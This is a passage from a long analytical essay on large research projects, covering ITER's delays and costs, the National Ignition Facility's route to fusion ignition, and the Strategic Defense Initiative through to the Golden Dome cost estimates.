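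Mismatched parts of the vacuum vessel were expensive to fix. South Korea and Europe made its nine sectors, each more than 14 meters tall, but the edges to be welded together were not accurate enough. Workers had to build them up with weld metal and machine them again. Corrosion had also cracked the thermal shields' cooling pipes, causing leaks, and the project replaced the pipes. Assembly of the core restarted only in September 2024. Pipes could have corroded in a national project too, so the seven-member structure doesn't explain all of the delay. But Barabaschi concedes that organizational complexity and political constraints contributed substantially to the overruns.

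### Cost and schedule

The table gives the main plans. The euro figures are for Europe's share alone, in 2008 prices.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 8 years after a construction license | No fixed date | About $2.8 billion for all members (1989 dollars) |
| 2010 | 2018–19 | 2027 | €6.6 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €12 billion |
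| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €16.0 billion |

*Auditors warn of Iter cost increase* (Research Professional News, 2014) gives the 2010 estimate and reports that ITER was already at least 30 months late. The auditors later put the cost increase at 82 percent, according to *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (Research Professional News, 2018). The last figure is Fusion for Energy's estimate at the end of 2025. After inflation, Europe's cost has grown about 2.4-fold since 2010, and the date for using tritium has slipped by 12 years.

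ITER's managers say the latest delay is smaller than it looks. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test at 100,000 amperes, while the research phase that starts in 2034 is meant to reach 15 million. Barabaschi called the canceled test "rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. ITER (2024) puts full magnetic energy three years later than the 2016 plan did, and tritium four years later. The comparison is fair, although the 2016 dates were already late. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025), which criticizes the project's decisions, expects no tritium plasma before late 2041 or 2042.

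The European Court of Auditors examined the new plan's consequences for Europe in September 2025. Fusion for Energy's estimate of its total costs had risen in one year from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion, mostly because of the plan. At the end of 2025 the estimate was €27.6 billion in that year's prices, of which €23.3 billion was for building ITER. The rest covers operation and related projects, including a facility for testing materials. Nobody publishes a reliable total for all seven members, since each pays its own manufacturers in its own currency. If the other members' parts cost what they would in Europe, construction would come to about €51 billion, but this is a rough guide because wages and prices differ.

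The auditors accepted that the old plan had to change, but they were more worried about the new plan's assumptions. The ITER Council, where the members' governments sit, had let the project work to the 2024 plan without formally approving it. The treaty behind ITER expires in 2042, two years before the planned date for reaching a gain of 10. The Council can extend the treaty by ten years, to 2052, but the plan runs until 2059. France's permit also lapses unless the reactor is operating before April 2037 or the government grants more time. The auditors also warned that the European Union and France might not be able to keep up the higher payments, that the changes to Europe's parts could affect innovation, and that fusion projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant.

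### Assembly in 2025 and 2026

Construction has gone much faster since the repairs. The core consists of nine modules, each containing a sector of the vessel, two large magnets and a thermal shield. Workers needed 18 months to assemble and install a module in 2021, but as little as 6.5 months in 2025. They lowered the first of the current series into place in April 2025 and the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the 2024 plan.

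The seventh module followed on November 25–26, 2026. Crews had to lower it between two modules already in place, with 5 centimeters to spare on each side, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026). The module and its lifting equipment together weighed 1,400 tonnes. Europe delivered its last vessel sector in October, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported, and all the large components of the core are now on site. The last two modules should be in place by mid-2027. Workers will then weld the nine sectors into a ring.

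This is progress, but the managers set the 2024 schedule after they knew about the faulty parts, so it is easier to beat than the earlier ones. Much work also remains, since Europe had paid only about 51 percent of its expected construction cost by the end of 2025. The figure in its accounts a year earlier was 69 percent, and it fell because the accountants switched to the new plan's higher estimate.

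### Should the members have committed to one large machine?

The best argument for ITER is that physicists need to study a plasma that mostly heats itself. Fusion supplies a share Q/(Q + 5) of the plasma's total heating, where Q is the energy gain. That share was little more than a tenth in JET's best shot and would be two-thirds at a gain of 10. Operators would then directly control only a third of the heating, and the rest would depend on the temperature and density they are trying to control. No experiment with weak self-heating can show how such a plasma behaves over several minutes.

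ITER should also teach engineers things they will need for any large tokamak. According to *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023), it should provide the first data on how neutrons combine with other stresses to damage tungsten, and the first test of a complete tungsten divertor under high heat. The project has already brought some benefits. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the superconductor niobium-tin. Suppliers raised this to 100 tonnes a year at the peak and delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. The members also now have companies that can build very large magnets, which they would not have if they had simply sent money to France.

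The case against ITER is that its designers had to choose the magnets decades before the machine would run. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of the field, and the fusion power in each cubic meter grows with the square of the pressure. A field twice as strong can therefore give 16 times as much power from the same volume. Newer superconductors can produce much stronger fields than niobium-tin, and private companies are now using them to build smaller tokamaks. ITER can't switch to these superconductors without starting again. Barabaschi acknowledges that conventional magnets are one reason ITER is so large.

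However, he doubts that smaller machines are the answer. They spread their exhaust heat over less surface, which worsens one of the hardest problems, and a breeding blanket has to be about 1.3 meters thick whatever the size of the plasma. Tightly packed parts can also raise costs. These are good objections to a compact power station, but they are weaker against a compact experiment, which needs no blanket and could run in short pulses. Such an experiment, like the canceled Compact Ignition Tokamak, could test self-heating sooner and more cheaply, even if engineers learned less from it about running a reactor for hours.

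China, South Korea, Germany, Switzerland and the United States kept their own tokamaks running, so the charge that ITER absorbed the whole field goes too far. ITER's engineers relied on those machines to test the pellet injectors and study tungsten walls. But ITER also determined much of the machines' research, and some of that research lost its purpose when ITER's design changed. In 2018 Europe's fusion planners saw strong reasons to keep JET running until close to ITER's first plasma. JET, the only tokamak still able to use tritium, closed at the end of 2023 even though ITER's first plasma had been delayed. By then JET had spent more than a decade with a wall like the one ITER was about to abandon.

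## Building to a computer prediction: the National Ignition Facility

ITER's designers sized their machine by extending a trend measured on smaller tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, depended more on computer simulations, which predicted that a tiny capsule of fusion fuel could release more energy than the laser delivered. Livermore completed NIF in 2009, missed its 2012 deadline for ignition and succeeded in December 2022. The government built NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons, which the United States stopped testing underground in 1992.

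### One shot, step by step

A laser-fusion shot uses no magnetic field to hold the plasma. Only the fuel's own inertia keeps it together, for less than a tenth of a billionth of a second, so the fuel has to be extremely dense. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues (2024), in *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, describe the shot of December 5, 2022:

1. The 192 beams sent 2.05 megajoules of ultraviolet light through holes in the ends of a hohlraum, a hollow cylinder of gold-lined uranium about 11 millimeters tall.
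2. The light heated the cylinder's inner wall, which filled the space with X-rays at a temperature of about 3.5 million degrees.
3. The X-rays struck a diamond capsule 2 millimeters wide, lined with 220 micrograms of frozen deuterium and tritium. The capsule's surface blew off like rocket exhaust and drove the rest inward at nearly 400 kilometers per second.
4. The implosion squeezed the frozen fuel to more than 1,000 times its original density and heated the gas at the center, the "hot spot", to about 5 keV.
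5. Fusion in the hot spot produced helium nuclei, which heated it faster than it could cool. The burn spread into the colder fuel around it until the fuel blew apart.

Very little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. The gains that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report imply that the capsule absorbed about 260 of the laser's 2,050 kilojoules and that compression put only about 18 into the fuel. Fusion then released 3,150 kilojoules, although only about 4 percent of the fuel burned.

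The implosion also has to be almost perfectly round. The capsule must shrink to about one 40,000th of its original volume, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors. Its radius therefore shrinks about 34-fold, from 1 millimeter to 0.03. If one side moves 1 percent faster than the other, it ends up about 0.01 millimeters ahead, a third of the final radius.

### The bet on the codes

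No existing laser could ignite such a capsule, so nobody could test a complete design before building NIF. Livermore's physicists used results from Livermore's earlier Nova laser and the University of Rochester's Omega laser to develop computer codes that simulate the light, the X-rays and the implosion. According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, the models predicted that 1.8 megajoules of laser light would be enough for ignition. But NIF was to be nearly 60 times as powerful as any earlier laser.

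The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), published the year construction began, found that the codes could not yet calculate the whole process in three dimensions. Nova's data on how the hohlraum wall moves during a shot were consistent with NIF's design but could not show whether the movement would spoil the implosion. Stephen Bodner, who had directed laser fusion at the Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in 1995 that plasma instabilities and unpredictable magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition required.

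JASON, a group of outside experts, was also doubtful, judging in 2005 and again in 2009 that ignition in 2010 was unlikely. But Livermore's scientists were so confident in their target that they planned the first attempt at only 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules, about two-thirds of the energy NIF was designed to deliver. In early experiments at 1.2 megajoules, plasma in the hohlraum had deflected 6 percent of the laser light, well within their limit of 15 percent.

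### From $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion

The first four rows of the table come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000). The totals include research that supported construction.

| Estimate | Building and laser (billions) | Supporting research (billions) | Total (billions) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $1.07 | $1.00 | $2.07 | 2002 |
| 1997 | $1.20 | $1.04 | $2.24 | 2004 |
| 2000, Department of Energy | $2.12 | $1.14 | $3.26 | 2008 |
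| 2000, GAO | $2.12 | $1.77 | $3.89 | 2008 |
| Reported at completion | – | – | $3.5 | 2009 |

GAO's 2000 estimate was higher than the department's mainly because GAO included $491 million for designing and making targets. The department soon raised its own estimate to $3.45 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Ignition Facility*. The final figure was close to that, and more than 50 percent above the 1997 estimate.

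Officials told GAO they had known the original budget was too low. They accepted it because they thought Congress would not pay more and because NIF mattered so much to Livermore's future. They set aside only 15 percent for surprises, when outside engineers considered 25 to 35 percent realistic. They started construction before finishing essential research, then had to change the building and the laser to fit the results. To save money, managers dismantled a prototype laser that could have helped them solve some of NIF's technical problems.

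Livermore also hid NIF's problems. In December 1998 one of its engineers told the head of the laser program that NIF would run $100 million to $400 million over budget. More than two dozen senior managers knew about the problems by March 1999, when an outside contractor called NIF by far the best-managed federal project it had reviewed. Nobody had told the contractor's reviewers about the problems. An Energy Department official and NIF's project manager also edited the reviewers' draft before it went to Congress. In June the Secretary of Energy publicly declared NIF on time and within budget, and he learned otherwise only in August. A task force of his advisory board concluded that "no one gets a passing grade on NIF management" (AIP's FYI, *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns*, 2000).

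Some of the savings during construction only postponed costs until the experiments began. Managers deferred about $50 million of safety equipment, including concrete doors to block radiation, and in late 2009 they had to stop experiments for several months to install it. They also deferred a $42 million X-ray instrument for watching the capsule implode, although scientists told GAO that without it they would find it harder to explain why a shot succeeded or failed.

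### The campaign that failed

The National Ignition Campaign began in 2005 to prepare and run the first experiments, and its budget grew from $1.6 billion to about $2 billion. It had until September 2012 to achieve ignition, which at NIF means releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. NIF opened without most of the instruments and other equipment that ignition experiments needed. Installing and testing these took about half of the three years available, according to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, which Livermore scientists helped write.

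The scientists tracked progress with an "ignition threshold factor", calculated from a shot's fusion yield and the density of its compressed fuel. A shot that released 1 megajoule would score 1. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012), a summary of outside experts' opinions by an official who had helped oversee NIF, reports that the best score by the summer of 2012 was 0.1. State-of-the-art simulations had predicted that the same designs would ignite, or at least produce substantial self-heating.

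Reaching a tenth of the required conditions produced far less than a tenth of the energy, because the fuel was not yet heating itself much. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report that the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy rose about a thousandfold between 2011 and December 2022. The first shots must therefore have released only a few kilojoules, several hundred times less than a megajoule.

Scientists had derived the threshold factor by fitting the results of hundreds of simulations (National Research Council, *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy*, 2013). They were therefore judging how close they were to ignition partly with the same kind of codes that had wrongly predicted that they would reach it.

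Three main effects had reduced the yield:

- **Mix.** Bits of the capsule wall got into the fuel and cooled it by radiating X-rays. Yields dropped sharply once the implosion passed 300 kilometers per second, while the design called for 370. Designers had expected to burn the capsule down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but the trouble began at 0.40.
- **Asymmetry.** The fuel was denser at the capsule's poles than elsewhere, so some of the energy of the implosion was wasted.
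- **Interaction between the laser and the plasma.** By 2012 the plasma in the hohlraum was deflecting more than 16 percent of the light, according to a talk by Livermore's Rosen (2014). This weakened the X-rays and made the implosion harder to keep round.

Modelers had to adjust the calculated X-ray drive by as much as 60 percent to match the measured implosions. A better description of how the capsule material behaves under pressure cut the correction to about 20 percent, which the reviewers still considered a serious anomaly. The peak pressure was a third to a half of what ignition required.

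Crandall's reviewers praised the laser, which worked very well. Their main concern was that the codes' predictions were too far from the experimental results to be of much use in choosing what to try next. None of them thought ignition was likely by the end of 2012, and they wanted a broader research program if the remaining experiments made no real progress.

In a 2016 review, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that funds NIF, blamed the failure on missing physics in the codes and "a failed approach to scientific program management". According to *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (AIP's FYI, 2016), the agency's new goal was to find out by 2020 whether NIF could ignite at all.

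### Ten years of repairs

The recovery came from a series of changes to the target and the laser pulse, which Abu-Shawareb and colleagues describe in an appendix. The figures below are energy gains, meaning the fusion energy released divided by the energy of the laser light.

| Period | Main changes | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Original plastic capsule | About 0.0015 |
| About 2013 | Gentler implosion, less sensitive to flaws in the capsule | 0.015 |
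| 2017 | Diamond capsule, less gas in the hohlraum | 0.03 |
| Early 2021 | Larger capsule | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | Smoother capsule, thinner fill tube, smaller laser entrance holes | 0.72 |
| December 2022 | Thicker capsule, more laser energy | 1.5 |

Researchers first improved the implosions by changing the laser pulse so that small bumps on the capsule grew more slowly. They then found new problems, including the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. From 2014 they put less gas in the hohlraum, which almost eliminated one kind of light loss and delivered 15 percent more energy to the capsule. Diamond is denser than plastic, so a diamond capsule could implode in 7 or 8 billionths of a second instead of 12 to 16. That left less time for plasma from the wall to get in the way of the beams.

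Better instruments helped researchers find the remaining faults. Images and neutron measurements showed, for example, that the hot spot was drifting to one side. The hohlraum's diagnostic windows were part of the cause because they made the X-rays uneven, so engineers moved the windows. They also narrowed the capsule's fill tube from 5 to 2 thousandths of a millimeter, because material from around the tube was leaking into the hot spot. Smaller entrance holes in the hohlraum kept more X-rays inside, which allowed a longer laser pulse.

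On August 8, 2021, a shot with these changes produced 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.89 megajoules of laser energy. It was the first laboratory shot in which fusion heated the fuel faster than the fuel could cool. Many physicists count that as ignition, although the shot fell short of NIF's official definition. The result was hard to repeat. In five similar shots, small differences in the capsules and the laser pulses cut the yield by factors of roughly two to five.

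The team responded with a design that had more margin. New shields for the optics let the laser deliver 2.05 megajoules, and a capsule about 7 percent thicker held the fuel together longer. The first test, in September 2022, released 1.2 megajoules, with a flattened hot spot. Researchers compared the result with their simulations, adjusted the balance between the inner and outer beams, and tried again in December, when the shot released 3.15 megajoules.

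This time the prediction was good. The team had combined simulations with a statistical model trained on earlier NIF shots, which showed how much real capsules and laser pulses varied. Together these gave an average expected yield of about 2.5 megajoules. The physics codes had improved too, but the statistical model drew on years of results from the laser itself, which nobody had in 2009. Even then, two repeats in 2023 gave gains of 1.9 and 1.

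### The record and the damaged optics

On April 7, 2025, NIF released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The team credited a better-made target and better laser delivery. The same design had given a gain of only 2.4 in an earlier test. The yield was still the record in April 2026, when *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) appeared.

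The gain is far lower when measured against the electricity NIF uses. The facility typically consumes about 100 times as much energy as its laser delivers, so the December 2022 shot returned about 1.5 percent of the energy consumed, and the 2025 record shot about 4 percent. A power station that turned 40 percent of its fusion heat into electricity would need a gain on laser light of 250 just to run a laser like NIF's. With a laser ten times as efficient, it would need a gain of 25. NIF's designers chose the laser for the best chance of ignition and did not try to make it efficient.

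By early 2026 NIF could no longer repeat its record shot. Debris was damaging the final optics, the glass components closest to the target, so Livermore had temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9. In *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), NIF's director blamed delays in maintenance funding. He expected to restore 2.05 megajoules in the summer of 2026 by refurbishing the 32 worst beamlines, and to consider a return to 2.2 megajoules in fiscal 2027. An advisory group had already called optics damage NIF's most challenging technical issue in 1999, and GAO warned the next year that frequently replacing the optics would make high-energy shots much more expensive than planned.

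Livermore also plans to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules by 2032, 18 percent above NIF's previous maximum, at an estimated cost of $470 million to $1 billion. It expects yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record. This is another extrapolation, though a much shorter one than the jump from Nova. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that the agency had no performance measures for a $492 million program to maintain NIF and two other fusion facilities.

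### Why the money kept coming

In 1999 Congress told the Energy Department to produce a new cost and schedule for NIF by June 2000 or prepare to terminate it. The department sent interim figures with few details and no termination plan, and construction continued. The Secretary of Energy promised to cover the overrun from the existing nuclear weapons budget, so part of the money came out of other weapons research.

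The weapons mission also protected NIF when ignition failed, whereas Livermore's abandoned magnetic mirror had no second purpose. The department had planned to use about 85 percent of its NIF experiments for weapons physics. Many of these tested how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure and did not require ignition, so officials told GAO in 2010 that missing the 2012 deadline would have no immediate effect on the weapons program.

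Failure could even be a reason for more research. NIF's sponsors had warned that a long-term failure to ignite might reveal errors in the codes they used to judge whether aging weapons would still work. After the campaign, Crandall said that discovering the codes were wrong had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from old nuclear tests, which he called extremely important to the program. It is useful to find such errors before anyone relies on the codes to certify a warhead. But if both ignition and failure count as successes for the weapons program, Congress can't use either result to decide whether to continue.

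Bodner rejected the weapons argument, saying that conditions inside NIF's targets differed so much from those in a weapon that applying the results would be "outrageously irresponsible". Stephen Dean, the former fusion official, thought the department had shifted its emphasis to weapons because "they don't want to be held to ignition". The department had shifted its emphasis, but the weapons mission had been part of the case for NIF from the beginning.

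NIF has been more useful to weapons scientists since it achieved ignition. In October 2025, Livermore exposed plutonium from an old warhead design and its replacement to neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot to study whether the material would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. In a laboratory, only a shot that ignites produces such an intense burst of neutrons.

### Was the original plan right?

The original laser design was sound. The December 2022 shot achieved ignition with the same 192 beams and the same indirect method, using only 14 percent more energy than the design specified. In 2012 some reviewers had doubted that NIF was powerful enough, and in 2016 Bodner said that the government's review confirmed his prediction that plasma instabilities would prevent ignition. He was right that the instabilities were a serious obstacle, but they did not prevent ignition.

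The plan was wrong about the target and the date. Livermore originally hoped for ignition by 2003. By the time it achieved ignition, researchers had changed the capsule's material and thickness, the gas in the hohlraum, the size of the entrance holes and the shape of the laser pulse. They found most of these changes through years of experiments on separate parts of the problem, as the reviewers had recommended. The decade of slower work therefore deserves most of the credit for ignition, though it would have been impossible without the laser.

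Researchers could have done some of that work before 2009, by keeping the prototype laser and finishing the diagnostic instruments first, but a smaller machine would not have exposed the codes' worst errors. The sharp drop in yield above 300 kilometers per second appeared in full-scale implosions, and experiments on Omega had reached only lower speeds and pressures.

NIF could recover from those errors because the target, its most uncertain part, was also the easiest to replace. Every shot destroys the target, so trying a new design means making another capsule and hohlraum but keeping the same $3.5 billion laser. ITER's engineers can't change their magnets or the size of their vessel as easily.

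## Funding a goal beyond known physics: the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s scientists at Livermore, which later built NIF, were working on a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. It was one of the weapons considered for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American program to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan launched the program in a televised speech on March 23, 1983. He asked the scientists who had created nuclear weapons for a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in Time's *Reagan for the Defense*). Until then the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation, which Reagan conceded had worked (*Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1983).

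Unlike fusion researchers, who had to understand a plasma, the designers of a missile defense faced an opponent who could change his missiles once he saw what they were building.

### The parts of the plan

A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. It then releases its warheads and any decoys, which coast through space for about 20 minutes before falling on their targets. The best time to attack is while the engines are burning, because one hit destroys everything on board. Physicists estimated that the Soviet Union could put half a million warheads and decoys into space. Even if the defense destroyed 80 percent of the missiles during launch, it would still have to sort through 100,000 objects.

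Planners considered putting lasers in orbit, or keeping them on the ground and redirecting their light with orbiting mirrors. Particle accelerators in space would damage missiles from the inside or help distinguish heavy warheads from light decoys. Small interceptors would destroy their targets by colliding with them. Battle-management software would have to detect the attack, track every object, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had worked.

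### The physicists' study of 1987

Scientists disagreed so sharply about Reagan's goal that the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional association, set up a group to study laser and particle-beam weapons. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group. Several members worked at defense laboratories, so the group was not simply opposed to weapons research. It examined the beams, mirrors, tracking, power supplies and the weapons' ability to survive an attack, but not their cost.

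The table is based on Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. Some of the required values are calculated from the factors the report gives.

| Device | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | 100 times |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
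| Excimer laser (ultraviolet) | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser | 1 megawatt at peak | 0.1–1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Neutral particle beam | About 1 milliampere at high energy | Over 100 milliamperes | 100 times |

A free-electron laser sends fast electrons through a row of magnets, which make them wiggle and give off light. The group wanted an average of 1 gigawatt from the ground, delivered in pulses with a peak power of 10¹¹ to 10¹² watts. Experimenters had reached 10⁶ watts at the right wavelength, about a thousandth of a millimeter, so the shortfall was between

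10¹¹ / 10⁶ = 100,000 and 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000

They had produced a gigawatt at a wavelength of 8 millimeters, but a beam at that wavelength would spread too widely to be of use against a distant missile. After traveling a distance L, a beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D makes a spot roughly λL/D wide. With an 8-meter mirror and a target 1,000 kilometers away, the 8-millimeter beam makes a spot a kilometer wide, compared with about 12 centimeters for a beam with a wavelength of about 1 micrometer.

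Fusion researchers raised their laboratory power output 100-million-fold in 20 years, so gaps of this size do not prove that a goal is impossible. But SDI needed many such improvements at once, and they depended on each other. For example, a stronger beam would need mirrors that could survive it. The group estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether beam weapons could work.

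The Soviet Union could have used that same decade to harden its missiles, add decoys or find ways to attack the satellites, which move in predictable orbits and carry delicate mirrors. Even a laser too weak to stop a missile attack might be strong enough to blind the defense.

Supporters of SDI disputed the study. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos challenged it on ten technical points in a published debate with its chairmen (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel). The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* called it basically good physics but argued that the group had missed how quickly the research was advancing. The later development of the iodine laser partly supports Heritage's argument. In 2010, 23 years after the study, a megawatt-class iodine laser carried by a Boeing 747 destroyed a test missile during launch. The laser's power had risen at least a hundredfold, but its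 range was short, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said that a useful weapon would need 20 to 30 times more power.

### The X-ray laser dispute

Livermore's bomb-powered device was designed to turn part of the energy from a nuclear explosion into X-ray laser beams in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. Scientists could test it fully only by setting off a bomb underground, and the results were secret.

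In December 1983 Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to Reagan's science adviser that test results for the laser were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. He thought it was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for the program, drafted a letter explaining that many physics questions remained open. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't.

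A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, about a more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He said a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it, though Woodruff did brief Nitze in person.

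In April 1985 Lowell Wood, another Livermore physicist, briefed the director of the CIA using test results that the laboratory found to be incorrect and revised that summer. Woodruff resigned as associate director in October and later filed a grievance. Favorable reports about the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

GAO found that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's own, had been similar to most of the statements he criticized, although the affair is often told as a story of two enthusiasts who misled the government. In January 1984, Woodruff had described two of the three disputed measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". GAO did not judge which statements were accurate, and the Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about this. Officials who had received the claims told an Energy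 Department investigator that they did not feel misled, but the investigator was a former director of Livermore.

The optimism therefore went well beyond Teller and Wood. Woodruff had estimated in his letter to Nitze that about $150 million a year could bring the original, less powerful design within reach, and Batzel told GAO that he objected to the letter because it discussed budgets. The laser never became a usable weapon, but even the program's internal critic was arguing for more money, and hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories could check the results.

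### Software that nobody could test

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined SDI's panel on battle-management computing and resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he explained why he thought nobody could ever trust the program's software.

An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between, because a small change in load has a small effect. In software, by contrast, one unusual combination of inputs can cause a complete failure, and a large program has far too many combinations to test. Programmers make software reliable by running it in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong, sometimes during a war.

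SDI's programmers could not do that. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a rehearsal, and a real one would end before they could fix the software. They would also have to write it without knowing what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, or which American satellites would still be working. Parnas concluded that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is correct, and programmers have since proved much larger programs correct than anyone could in 1985. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas argued that nobody had the information to write one. The Eastport Study Group (1986), a panel that advised SDI's managers, was more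 optimistic about the software. It favored a looser network whose parts could work independently. The parts would be easier to test, but the whole system would still be untested against a real attack.

Some colleagues told Parnas that they agreed with him but wanted the program to continue because it might pay for good research. He answered that if the research was good, other agencies could fund it through people able to judge it. He wrote that everyone on his panel stood to profit if SDI continued. Norton Zinder's committee had found much the same problem in the virus program's review panels.

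### A smaller goal for the same money

The table gives SDI's approximate appropriations in dollars of the time, leaving out related spending by the Energy Department.

| Fiscal year | Billions |
|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.4 |
| 1986 | $2.8 |
| 1987 | $3.2 |
| 1988 | $3.6 |
| 1989 | $3.7 |
| 1990 | $3.6 |
| 1991 | $2.9 |
| 1992 | $4.1 |
| 1993 | $3.8 |
| Total | $29 |

According to a George Mason University archive's introduction to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), SDI had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century and was the costliest government research project in American history. That total must include the programs that followed SDI, and Apollo cost more when adjusted for inflation.

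SDI's managers were already shifting from beam weapons to interceptors while the physicists were writing their study. In 1987 the Pentagon approved a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. The most ambitious interceptor design, Brilliant Pebbles, also came from Livermore. Each interceptor would orbit inside its own small satellite with its own sensor, so it would not depend on a few large, vulnerable satellites to find targets (Foreign Policy Research Institute [FPRI], 2026).

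In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping an accidental or limited attack of up to 200 warheads, about 2 percent of the Soviet long-range arsenal. After inflation, Congress still gave the program almost as much in 1992 as in 1988. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defense secretary, replaced SDI's management with the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The budget fell to about $2.8 billion the next year.

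### Moscow, sensors and interceptors

SDI's defenders often credit it with helping to end the Cold War. Margaret Thatcher, then British prime minister, called it the most important decision of Reagan's presidency. Mikhail Gorbachev took the program seriously enough to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons conditional on keeping SDI in the laboratory at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed.

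In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, even though Reagan had not given up SDI. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied the papers of a Soviet defense official, found that Moscow soon turned from matching the American program to cheaper countermeasures, as the APS group had expected. That shift makes it unlikely that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about how much SDI influenced Gorbachev's other decisions. Any value it had in bargaining depended on Soviet leaders believing that the shield might work, which gave American officials a reason not to discuss its weaknesses too openly.

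The case for SDI's technology is stronger. Its lightweight sensors flew on Clementine, a spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994. SDI also paid for much of the development of "hit-to-kill" interceptors, which destroy a warhead by ramming it. The Army first hit a dummy warhead this way in June 1984, in a project that began before Reagan's speech. Shorter-range interceptors have since shot down missiles in combat. The long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, have hit their targets in somewhat more than half of their tests. These weapons are useful, but they do not make nuclear missiles obsolete.

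### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in January 2025 and soon named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, now estimates that deploying it will cost $185 billion over ten years (The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion*, 2026). FPRI considers Golden Dome more or less the same program as Brilliant Pebbles, which came 35 years earlier.

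In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that developing such a shield and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. Acquiring the system would account for just over $1 trillion of that, with about 70 percent of the acquisition cost going to space-based interceptors.

The space interceptors cost so much because satellites in low orbits keep moving. At any moment most are over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defense needs thousands to keep a few within reach of a launch. CBO's design uses 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost together, or 780 per missile. Each satellite would last about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy about 30,000 over 20 years, as Army Recognition reports. The interceptor layer alone would cost roughly $70 billion for each missile it could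 engage at once.

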